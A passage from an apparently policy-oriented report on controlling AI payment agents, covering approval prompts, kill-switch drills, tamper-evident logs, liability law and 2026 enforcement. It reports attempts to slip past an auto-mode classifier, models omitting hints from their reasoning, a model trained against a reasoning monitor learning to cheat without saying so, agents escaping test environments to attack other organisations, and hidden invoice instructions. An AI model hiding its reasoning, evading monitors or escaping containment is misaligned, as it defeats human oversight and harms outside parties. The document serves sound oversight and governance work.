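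Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The fall during a session also fits NIST's warning. Accounts staff who know their suppliers may do much better than 13.6%, but the manufacturer could find out only by occasionally slipping a false invoice into the queue.

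The FSB's draft suggests a second approver for large transactions. If each approver independently caught 13.6% of dangerous requests, the two together would catch only about 25% (1 − 0.864²). The share could be lower in practice if each approver checks less carefully because the other is also checking.

Many users avoid the approval prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A company that relies on approval therefore has to prevent users from turning the prompts off.

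### Fewer approvals and better ones

Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands but missed 116, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. When the testing firm Apollo Research tried synthetic examples designed to get past it, it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In Sharma and colleagues' study, auto mode left more unused access open than the other four systems. Stephen T also warns that a monitoring agent may fail in the same way as the agent it watches if both are built on the same or a similar model.

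The evidence supports using automated checks for routine actions, where human review seems weak, but it doesn't justify removing people from the most serious decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People may review better when the decision is larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another design rather than any danger, but they show that users read plans closely enough to object. NIST points to a similar idea, in which a person approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions and the agent then asks less often. The manufacturer's clerk could approve the morning's list of 30 payments, and the payment system would refuse any others.

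That last step has to be automatic. Stephen T wants software outside the model to enforce spending caps, lists of permitted recipients and limits on speed. These limits would be the same on every payment channel, because otherwise an agent, or a criminal steering it, could use the channel with the weakest limits. People would set the limits, look at exceptions and check a sample of decisions. In the Knight case, a cap that blocked further orders would have worked even though the people watching the screen did not know what to do.

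### A stop that a company has to test

A firm can satisfy a requirement to "have a kill switch" on paper, so it would not have helped Knight much. Stephen T's proposal to the FSB is more demanding because it calls for regular exercises like those for disaster recovery, as well as the time limit for full deactivation described earlier. He writes that "deactivating the agent while its tokens remain live is not deactivation", so stopping the program alone would not count.

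He cites a May 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals by the compliance company Wolters Kluwer. Asked where their institution was least prepared for AI risk, 34% chose kill-switch protocols and another 38% chose reporting an AI failure to regulators. These are opinions, not test results, but they suggest that many banks have not practised either.

A drill for the invoice agent might look like this. The time limits are examples, since the proposal leaves each firm to set its own.

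| Stage | Example target | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An automatic alert within 1 minute of unusual payments | Feed duplicate invoices to a test copy of the agent |
| Decision | Someone with authority to stop the agent responds within 2 minutes | Send the alert at 2 a.m. without warning |
| Revocation | Every system refuses the agent within 1 minute | Try each token and open session, including the sub-agents' |
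| Unfinished work | Staff identify every queued or partial payment within an hour | Stop the agent in the middle of a batch |
| Recovery | Staff process urgent invoices by hand the same day | Keep the agent off until the evening |

An agent making 5 calls a second could still make 1,200 calls in the 4 minutes between the first fault and full revocation. A limit of 20 payments an hour, of at most £10,000 each, caps the manufacturer's loss in that time at £200,000, so the drill should test the limit as well as the people.

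The proposed time limit starts only when someone decides to stop the agent, so it doesn't cover the detection and decision stages. A firm could always meet a 60-second limit and still repeat Knight's failure if its staff spent 45 minutes deciding whether to stop the agent. Stephen T separately addresses part of this by asking firms to check, at or near the moment of each action, that an agent's credentials haven't been revoked and its authorisation is current. Those checks would catch a stolen or cancelled credential, but not a properly authorised agent that is paying the wrong bills.

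Testing a shutdown on a copy of the system is safe, but the copy may lack a forgotten token or extra sub-agent that would cause trouble in real use. The manufacturer should therefore also disable the live agent occasionally, at a quiet time and with staff ready to take over.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. If a bank switches off an agent that blocks fraudulent payments, more fraud gets through while it is off. The gradual handover in the FSB's draft would suit such an agent better than a sudden shutdown. Stephen T notes that if many institutions automatically froze assets or cut connections at the same moment, payments between them could stop. A single time limit for stopping every agent would therefore be a mistake. A bank might require its payment agent to stop within seconds but give staff several minutes to take over from its fraud agent, and an examiner could test both.

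## Records that show what an agent did

After staff stop a faulty agent, they need to find out what it did. Bank records can show which payments went through, but not why the agent made them, whose authority it used or whether it broke a rule. That information has to come from the audit log, so the manufacturer must decide what to log before anything goes wrong.

### One payment, one record

The table shows what a usable record of the £4,200 payment might contain. In this example, the manufacturer lets the agent pay up to 5% above the order price without asking anyone.

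| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 02:14:07 | The order of events across several systems |
| Agent | payment-subagent-7, working for invoice-agent-2 | Which running copy acted |
| Person represented | Finance director, under a standing approval | Whose authority the agent used |
| Permission relied on | Token for one payment of up to £4,200 on order 1187 | Whether the agent stayed within its limits |
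| Tool called | Payment system, "send payment" | What kind of action it took |
| Inputs | Amount and bank account; the invoice, the £4,000 order and the buyer's message about delivery | What information the agent had |
| Result | Accepted by the bank, with a payment reference | Whether the money left the account |
| Approval | None required under version 3 of the payment rules | Whether a person should have agreed |
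| Versions | Exact versions of the model, instructions and tool list | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |

The software around the agent can copy most of this from the token and the payment request. Recording the versions takes more care, because a vendor may update the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

A log entry that reads only "payment sent" shows that something happened but doesn't contain enough detail to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that lists a database call but omits the query and the data returned.

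The approval field needs an entry even when nobody approved the payment. A blank could mean that the rules required no approval, or that a clerk approved the payment and the software failed to record it. The log should also include failed attempts. In another example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent fixed a problem or found a way around the check.

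One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues say that testing a rule against a log has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough to decide. Suppose the manufacturer requires a buyer's written acceptance for any payment above the order price. If the log never includes the order price, an auditor can't check any payment against the rule, however many records there are. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a deep result, but it gives engineers a practical way to start, by listing the company's rules and then logging every field that each rule mentions.

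### Protecting the log

An agent should not be able to write to its own log. The gateway in front of the payment system can write the entries instead and send them to a separate server. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents in environments without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete log records until a person reviews it. Either measure would have stopped their hypothetical patching agent from erasing the firewall logs.

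The gateway should write one entry before it forwards a payment and another when the bank replies, so a half-finished payment still leaves a record.

Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. It protects the log from the agent and from most employees, although an administrator with control of the storage may be able to get around it. A hash chain helps reveal such tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing the data almost always changes the hash. In a chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

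hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Real systems use a function H such as SHA-256, which covers every field and produces 64 characters. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment in pounds, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4,200 | 7 × 0 + 4,200 = 4,200 | 200 |
| 2 | £9,750 | 7 × 200 + 9,750 = 11,150 | 150 |
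| 3 | £1,310 | 7 × 150 + 1,310 = 2,360 | 360 |

Suppose a dishonest employee changes the second payment to £975. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 200 + 975 = 2,375, so the hash should be 375, but the log still has 150. If the employee also replaces 150 with 375, the third entry's hash is wrong, because 7 × 375 + 1,310 = 3,935 gives 935 and the log has 360.

The employee could then replace 360 with 935, which would make the whole chain consistent again. The auditor can catch this only if someone outside the employee's control has kept a copy of the original last hash, so the manufacturer could send the latest hash to its auditor every few minutes. With the saved copy, the auditor could also detect that an employee had deleted the third entry, which the two remaining entries would not show.

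(The toy function is easy to cheat. Changing £9,750 to £8,750 leaves the hash at 150. The designers of SHA-256 meant to make finding such a match impractical.)

A chain can't detect an action that nobody logged. If the agent finds a spare credential and contacts the bank directly, the gateway has nothing to record. A chain also can't detect an entry that was false from the start. An attacker who controls the gateway can send £9,750 and log £975, and the chain will preserve the false figure. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, criticises earlier work on auditing agents for trusting that the system captured events honestly. The best defence is a record from another source. The manufacturer can compare its log with the bank's statement every morning, which would reveal the £8,775 difference.

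Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Digital signatures let an outsider verify the records without relying on the system that produced them. Only two of the approaches to agent records that they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Speed is a weak reason to leave out such protection, since checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in their tests. For an agent that makes five calls a second, that is about 4% of the 200 milliseconds available for each call.

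### How much there is to keep

An agent that makes 5 calls a second all day produces 5 × 86,400 = 432,000 records. If each record is 4 kilobytes, the log grows by about 1.7 gigabytes a day. Over 183 days, roughly the minimum period for keeping logs under the EU AI Act, it reaches about 316 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive.

Four kilobytes is enough for the fields in the table but not for the model's full input. If each record also included a 400-kilobyte copy of that input, the total over 183 days would be almost 32 terabytes. Much of that would be repetition, because the software resends the model's earlier steps on each pass through the loop. The manufacturer can save space by storing each document once and putting only its hash in the records that refer to it.

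Reading the log is harder than storing it. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each record would need 1,200 hours to get through one day's entries. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore suggests combining human review with automated analysis. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, similarly suggests in *Data protection and privacy risks* (January 2026) that organisations may need a separate system, or another agent, to monitor the logs, interpret them and intervene. It also says that any record of an agent's decisions would need to be "readable, verifiable and accurate". A separate system can help people find the relevant entries, but its summary may also be wrong, so it can't replace the original records.

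### Whether written reasoning explains an action

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Before paying the invoice, the agent's model might write, "The buyer accepted a £200 delivery charge, so the amount is correct." An auditor would want to keep that sentence because nothing else in the log gives a reason in plain language. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes reasoning traces as a kind of evidence with no equivalent in traditional software.

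An agent's written reason for an action may not be what caused it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Similarly, hidden text in an invoice could influence the agent's model while the written reasoning referred only to matching amounts.

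A record of an agent's reasoning can still help people catch misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained a model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention. A vendor that trains its model to produce reassuring explanations could therefore make the record less useful as evidence.

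These results are compatible if investigators treat the model's written reasoning as a lead. If the model wrote that it was following an instruction in the invoice to settle every outstanding bill, the investigator knows which document to examine. If the model wrote only that the amounts matched, the invoice may still contain hidden text, so the investigator still has to read it. Written reasoning is also useful when it conflicts with what the agent did, and the six agencies recommend flagging such discrepancies.

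The manufacturer should therefore keep the model's reasoning, but label it as model output and store it apart from facts that the gateway recorded. The reasoning may be incomplete, because some vendors return only a summary. The two experiments used old models, so the percentages may be quite different for a current agent. The manufacturer's vendor could repeat the first experiment by planting a harmless hint in test invoices.

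### Full logs and data minimisation

The EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limit personal data to what an organisation needs for its purpose (data minimisation) and forbid keeping it longer than necessary (storage limitation). The invoice agent's log could easily breach both principles. It contains buyers' names and emails and the bank details of self-employed suppliers, so a thief who broke into it would find all of this in one place.

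*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a joint note by France's AI and Digital Council (CIANum) and its data protection authority (CNIL), asks for less data and fuller records. It observes that agents can draw on emails, browsing history and files, share them with other agents and keep them in memory, and that it is not always easy to show that all this is necessary. It suggests giving each agent a separate memory of limited size, in which information expires automatically. It also says people should be able to reconstruct the entire decision process. For each task, the user should be able to see which personal data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, what they exchanged and in what order.

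The note doesn't specify how long to keep such a record. According to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*, the note is exploratory and isn't presented as setting definitive regulatory expectations.

The ICO says organisations should not let an agent use information just because it might be useful one day. The same reasoning would rule out logging everything in case an investigator wants it later. But the ICO also expects organisations to be able to trace how an agent used personal information. It gives the example of a lettings company whose agent judges a prospective tenant on incorrect information. A future agent might draw on so many sources that nobody could find the original error. More logging would serve data protection in this case, because a record of those sources would help the tenant get the error corrected.

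The ICO is still working out what to require. On 8 October 2026 it opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. The call is not binding, but the answers will inform the ICO's guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence from the ICO. They cover structured logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions, tamper-evident records, and audit trails that show whose data the agent used. The ICO also conceded that policy alone can't solve many of the problems.

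Careful design removes much of the conflict. The manufacturer could keep a short record of each action for years and store the documents behind it separately for a shorter time. The record would contain only each document's hash, so staff could delete an email without breaking the chain.

Someone can recover a short item from its hash by guessing. A British bank account number has eight digits, so a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possibilities and find the one that matches. The program should therefore add a long random value to the number before hashing it, and staff should delete that value along with the document.

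Some of the conflict remains, because once staff delete the buyer's email, the log shows that the agent relied on an email but not that the email mentioned a £200 delivery charge. The manufacturer therefore has to keep the email for as long as someone might reasonably dispute the payment. The GDPR allows this, since the right to have data erased does not apply to data an organisation needs for a legal obligation or a legal claim. That exception covers an email that explains a payment, but the manufacturer would find it much harder to justify keeping a copy of the whole mailbox.

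### Reconstructing failures from logs

Researchers have found that even detailed logs often don't show what caused a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The researchers then tested whether automated methods could identify both from the logs. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

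The cause of a failure is hard to find partly because it is often not the last visible error. A paying agent may send money to the wrong account because a lookup agent misread the supplier's name several steps earlier. Newer models may well do better at finding the cause. The experts' answers are also judgements, so a method that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong.

*How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) compared the ordinary logs of multi-agent systems with records that connected events across agents. The connected records made it substantially easier to identify the agent at fault, while detailed local records, even in large volume, did not by themselves establish the cause. An investigator needs to connect the authority an agent received, the route its request took, the first use of that authority, and the confirmed result. For the duplicate payments, that means linking the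 finance director's delegation to the sub-agent's request and then to the bank's confirmation. Putting the same task number in every entry for a payment task would make this much easier.

Gruber and Hilgert investigated one assistant, OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that people run on their own computers. They copied the computer's disk after each action and compared it with the previous copy to see which files had changed. The most informative source was the session transcripts, which contain messages, tool calls and reasoning. An investigator who knows where these files are can reconstruct much of what the assistant did.

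However, the researchers performed the actions themselves, so they knew what to look for. The files were also intact. OpenClaw keeps most of its records in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, where an agent that can run commands under that user's account might be able to change them. The same input can also leave different traces each time, so an investigator can't confirm a theory just by repeating the request and comparing files.

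Nian and colleagues found that when ordinary logs are missing, investigators can recover some of the information about responsibility from other evidence. This partial information may be enough to find a bug but not to settle who should pay for a loss.

People outside the company have much less evidence of what an agent did. A supplier that receives a fraudulent email from an unknown agent, for example, has no access to the operator's log. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) concludes that existing ways of seeking redress fail unless a technical link connects what the victim saw to the agent vendor's logs. The vendor might know which customer was running the agent, but it needs a way to match the email to that customer's session.

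Matching logs from several companies is slow when they use different names for the same thing. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a way to audit agents and trace the causes of harm, cites two efforts towards a common format. One is "Agent audit trail", a 2026 draft submitted to the IETF. Anyone can submit a draft, and submission doesn't imply the IETF's endorsement. The other is a set of naming conventions for data about generative AI and agents, published in 2025. Shared names would let the manufacturer search its own log and its vendor's log for the same tool call, provided the vendor had recorded it.

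### Logs as proof of responsibility

Even a complete log needs a rule for dividing responsibility when several people or agents contributed to a failure. *HANSARD* cites one measure:

responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this one decision could change the outcome. Suppose a payment needs approval from either of two clerks, and both approve a false invoice. One clerk's refusal would have stopped it only if the other had also refused, so k is 1 and each clerk scores 1/2. If the company had required both approvals, either clerk could have stopped the payment alone, so k would be 0 and each would score 1.

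An investigator can't calculate this score from the two approvals without knowing which rule was in force, which is another reason to record the version of the rules. The score measures only how much a decision contributed to the result, so a clerk deceived by a perfect forgery could score 1 without having been careless.

To test whether investigators can establish responsibility from logs, researchers would need failures whose causes they already know. They could plant 100 faults in a working payment system, such as hidden instructions, outdated permissions and a faulty model update. Independent investigators would receive only the logs and try to identify the decisive step and the organisation responsible. The researchers would count correct answers, false accusations, and cases where investigators rightly concluded that the log was insufficient. They should repeat the trial with missing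 entries, with a gateway that writes false entries, and with agents from three different companies.

Investigators could also test a suspected cause by rerunning the task many times. If the agent paid a false invoice in 48 of 50 runs with the hidden text and in 1 of 50 without it, the text would almost certainly be the cause. The manufacturer could run this test only if it had kept the inputs and the vendor still offered the same version of the model.

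If investigators found the decisive step in most of the planted failures and rarely blamed the wrong party, a court or insurer would have good reason to rely on similar logs. If the investigators did no better than the 14.2% in Zhang and colleagues' study, a court or insurer could still use logs to prove that a payment happened and under whose authority, but should not use them alone to decide whether the manufacturer or its vendor was at fault.

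## How binding the requirements are in practice

A court or insurer that reads the manufacturer's log also has to decide what the manufacturer should have done, and it may consult voluntary guidance to do so. This can give the guidance real force, while a binding rule that nobody enforces may change little.

The three views of how to get companies to meet the requirements lead to different predictions. If existing duties are enough, banks should already control their agents better than companies without such duties. If the main problem is ignorance, companies should improve once someone publishes good guidance. If the problem is cost, many will wait until they face a penalty.

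### Bank examination

US bank regulators can fine a bank for an "unsafe or unsound" practice even if no rule mentions the technology involved. In 2020 the OCC fined Capital One $80 million after an intruder obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States. The intruder had used a confused deputy attack, exploiting a misconfigured firewall to obtain credentials that gave access to customers' files. The OCC faulted the bank for moving to cloud computing without an effective risk assessment and for correcting the weaknesses too slowly.

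Most of the pressure on banks comes privately, before any formal order. An examiner who finds a weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written demand that the bank fix it. A bank that ignores the demand risks a formal order, and a poor rating can hold up a merger. These demands are confidential, so outsiders can't count how many concern AI agents.

Under a rule that the OCC and other federal regulators adopted in 2021 (for the OCC, 12 CFR part 4, subpart F), supervisory guidance "does not have the force and effect of law". Examiners may cite guidance as an example of safe practice, but they may not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still object that a payment agent is able to empty an account and that nobody has tested a way to stop it.

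Banks have often treated nonbinding guidance as binding. The OCC told small banks that they did not need to revalidate their models every year, correcting "prior misinterpretations" of its guidance, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. In April 2026 the OCC (2026) withdrew the 2011 guidance on model risk, along with the matching booklet in its examiners' handbook. The replacement guidance states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for not complying with it.

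The OCC doesn't even expect banks to assess themselves against its November framework for examiners, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a cyber resilience paper from the Dubai Financial Services Authority, states in its disclaimer that it does not affect supervisory requirements or "signal" new ones.

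Bank examination works well for enforcing controls that prevent an obvious danger, such as a tested way to stop an agent. It works less well for finer points, such as whether each sub-agent needs its own key, because a bank can argue that its own arrangement is safe enough.

### Negligence, and the reward for following a framework

In a negligence claim, the injured party must show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Published guidance and common practice can both be evidence of what was reasonable, but a company can't always defend itself by showing that it did what its competitors did.

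The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale, and neither had a working radio to pick up the storm warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. The appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

Even if most companies still let several agents share one key, a supplier whose bank details leaked could argue that the manufacturer should have done better. The supplier could use the six cyber agencies' guidance to show that the danger and the remedy were public knowledge. The agencies' disclaimer protects them from liability, but it doesn't prevent a court from considering the guidance.

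A Canadian tribunal has already applied the duty of care to a company's chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about C$812 including fees and interest. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only supplied information, but the reasoning would apply at least as well to an agent that moves money.

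Even a victim who gets the defendant's logs may have no claim, because many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. However, Pennsylvania's supreme court allowed such a claim in 2018, brought by employees of the hospital group UPMC after criminals used their stolen data to file false tax returns.

Stephen T warns that missing records can hurt the defendant too, because an institution that can't show who authorised an agent's action, and within what limits, may face claims for repayment that it can't contest. He suggests asking whether the record would survive "independent examination", which is a stricter test than whether a log exists.

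Some states reward companies for following voluntary frameworks. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defence against a claim that poor security caused a data breach if it can show that its written security programme reasonably conformed to a listed framework. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53, its general catalogue of controls. When NIST revises a listed framework, the company has one year to conform to the new version. NIST can therefore change what a company in Ohio must do to keep its defence, without a new vote in the legislature.

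Ohio's defence would help if the invoice agent leaked personal data, but not if it paid a supplier twice, which isn't a data breach. Texas offers a similar defence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The defence is available to a company that discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. But the Act mainly prohibits intentional misuse, such as designing a system to encourage self-harm, so a company that had merely given its agent too much access would rarely need the defence.

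### Claims made to customers

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices, so a company can break the law by failing to provide a control it voluntarily promised. If the vendor of the invoice agent advertises an instant stop but the agent's tokens keep working for 15 minutes, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the advertisement as deceptive.

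The FTC took this approach with DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer. The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the software's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC made the order final in 2025.

Guidance has also helped the FTC in cases about unfair security. Hackers broke into the computers of the hotel company Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC sued. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what the law required. The appeals court rejected this argument in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), noting, among other things, that the FTC had published a guidebook in 2007 advising against many of the practices at issue. The guidebook was not binding, but it weakened Wyndham's claim that it had no fair notice.

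Three years later, in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the order did not identify any specific act that the company had to stop. The ruling supports the argument for specific rules on agents, because a general duty may be clear enough to show that a company was careless but too vague to tell it exactly what to change.

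The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each later violation. A company that misleads customers about an agent's controls may therefore pay little the first time, and it risks a large fine only if it does something similar again.

### Government contracts

NIST's SP 800-171, a set of 110 security requirements, is not binding by itself, but the US Department of Defense uses contract clauses to make it binding on companies that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information. In November 2025, the department began phasing into contracts its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, which checks whether contractors comply.

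The requirements fit AI agents surprisingly well. In the version that CMMC uses, a contractor must apply least privilege, keep audit records, and be able to contain an incident. It must also identify its users and "processes acting on behalf of users". NIST wrote that phrase with ordinary software in mind, but it also describes an AI agent. The requirements do not require a tested time limit for stopping such a process.

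Contractors that misreport their compliance can face financial penalties. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant later told the company that its true score was −142, but the company did not correct the figure for nearly a year, by which time the government had issued a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a contractor that obtains money dishonestly.

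The case was based on a false report as well as weak security, so contractors have a reason to find out what their agents can access before signing anything. But these rules would apply to the manufacturer only if it held such information, and then only to the systems involved. If the invoice agent ran on a separate network, CMMC might not cover it.

Federal agencies, including the tax authority, have a wider obligation because US law and government policy require them to apply controls from SP 800-53. The catalogue is optional for the manufacturer.

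### European harmonised standards

The EU also gives technical standards something close to the force of law. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it follows a harmonised standard that covers them. The Commission must first publish a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but must then prove compliance by other means.

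Harmonised standards could fill some of the Act's gaps on agents, such as its lack of rules on their permissions. If a standard specified narrow tool permissions, most providers would probably adopt them, since arguing for an alternative would cost more and might fail.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over crushed rock used in a building, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that the public was entitled to free access to harmonised standards on toy safety, because people must be able to find out what the law requires.

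Until the standard is finished, a provider gets no presumption of conformity from following a draft, and engineers still have to interpret the Act's general wording.

### Private contracts and insurance

Some of the most detailed obligations come from private companies. The card networks require businesses that handle card data to follow a security standard called PCI DSS, so a shop that wants to accept cards has little choice but to comply. The standard requires least privilege for software accounts as well as people, unique identities for users, and audit logs kept for at least a year.

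In 2014 the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's discovered that thieves had taken about 60,000 card numbers. Mastercard charged the bank that processed the chain's payments, and the bank passed about $1.9 million of charges on to the chain under their contract. The chain sought payment from its cyber insurer, but a federal court ruled for the insurer in 2016 because the policy excluded liabilities that the chain had accepted by contract. Cyber insurance therefore may not cover what a company owes under a private standard.

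Insurers also ask about controls before they sell a policy. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had falsely claimed to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The parties agreed to cancel the policy. A future application form might ask whether a company can revoke an agent's access, and a company that answered "yes" without checking would run the same risk of losing its coverage.

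This route works only if insurers are willing to cover AI, because an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect how the customer controls it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found large gaps in standard policies and counted a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The rise began from a small base.

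Customers may enforce compliance more effectively than regulators do. Kiteworks surveyed security and compliance staff for its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026). Over the previous year, 27% of their organisations had a customer or partner audit that required corrective action, 19% received a regulatory fine or penalty, and 15% lost a contract or were disqualified from one. These figures cover all compliance problems, including many unrelated to AI.

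Suppose the manufacturer trades in Britain, the EU and the United States. The routes reach it in very different circumstances:

| Route | When it would affect the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Bank examination | Only indirectly, if its bank asks questions about the agent |
| Negligence | After a loss, if the victim can prove carelessness |
| FTC Act | If it misleads people about the agent, or its poor security harms consumers |
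| Defence contracts | If the agent's systems hold protected government information |
| Ohio's defence | If someone sues over a data breach and it followed a listed framework |
| Harmonised standards | If it becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
| Card rules | If the agent can reach customers' card data |
| Insurance | When it applies for cover or makes a claim |

An ordinary invoice agent could fall outside most of these requirements for years. The supplier whose bank details it holds would depend for protection mainly on the manufacturer's fear of a lawsuit and on whatever the manufacturer's insurer and larger customers ask for.

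### Enforcement so far

None of the completed cases described here punished a company for how it controlled an AI agent. Knight Capital's router, Capital One's firewall and MORSECORP's networks were ordinary software. DoNotPay's settlement concerned claims about its product's quality, and Air Canada's chatbot gave bad information. These cases show only how regulators and courts might treat an agent's permissions, identity, stop mechanism or logs.

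Two government inquiries in 2026 came closer. Both followed incidents that summer in which AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. An OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, and an agent at Anthropic attacked three organisations.

In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand was 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency wants to compare the companies' public claims with what their systems did.

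On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. An investigation can therefore influence a company before regulators find any violation, although a demand for documents doesn't establish that the company broke the law.

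The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying the questions covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

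Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. An investigation could end in a fine of up to 3% of annual sales.

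The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act applies to tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a system or model on the market. Lawyers have questioned the Commission's authority because both incidents occurred during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission's reading has some appeal, since the organisations the agents attacked were not part of any test. But the exemption would mean little if it ended whenever a test went wrong. If the Commission relies on the duties of companies that sell general-purpose models, it could argue that the duty to assess risks covers how they test their next model. No court has decided the point.

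Even a large fine would do little to clarify the manufacturer's duties, because both inquiries concern the companies that develop the models, and the European one concerns duties that a deployer doesn't have. A decision could still influence deployers if it included an explanation of adequate containment, just as the FTC's guidebook counted against Wyndham.

### What organisations report having in place

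The most widely repeated figures on agent controls come from Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025). Kiteworks sells software for controlling sensitive data, so it benefits when readers conclude that they lack such controls. Its report found that 63% of organisations could not restrict an agent to approved tasks and data, and 60% could not quickly terminate a misbehaving one. Kiteworks calls the first control "purpose binding", which is close to least privilege.

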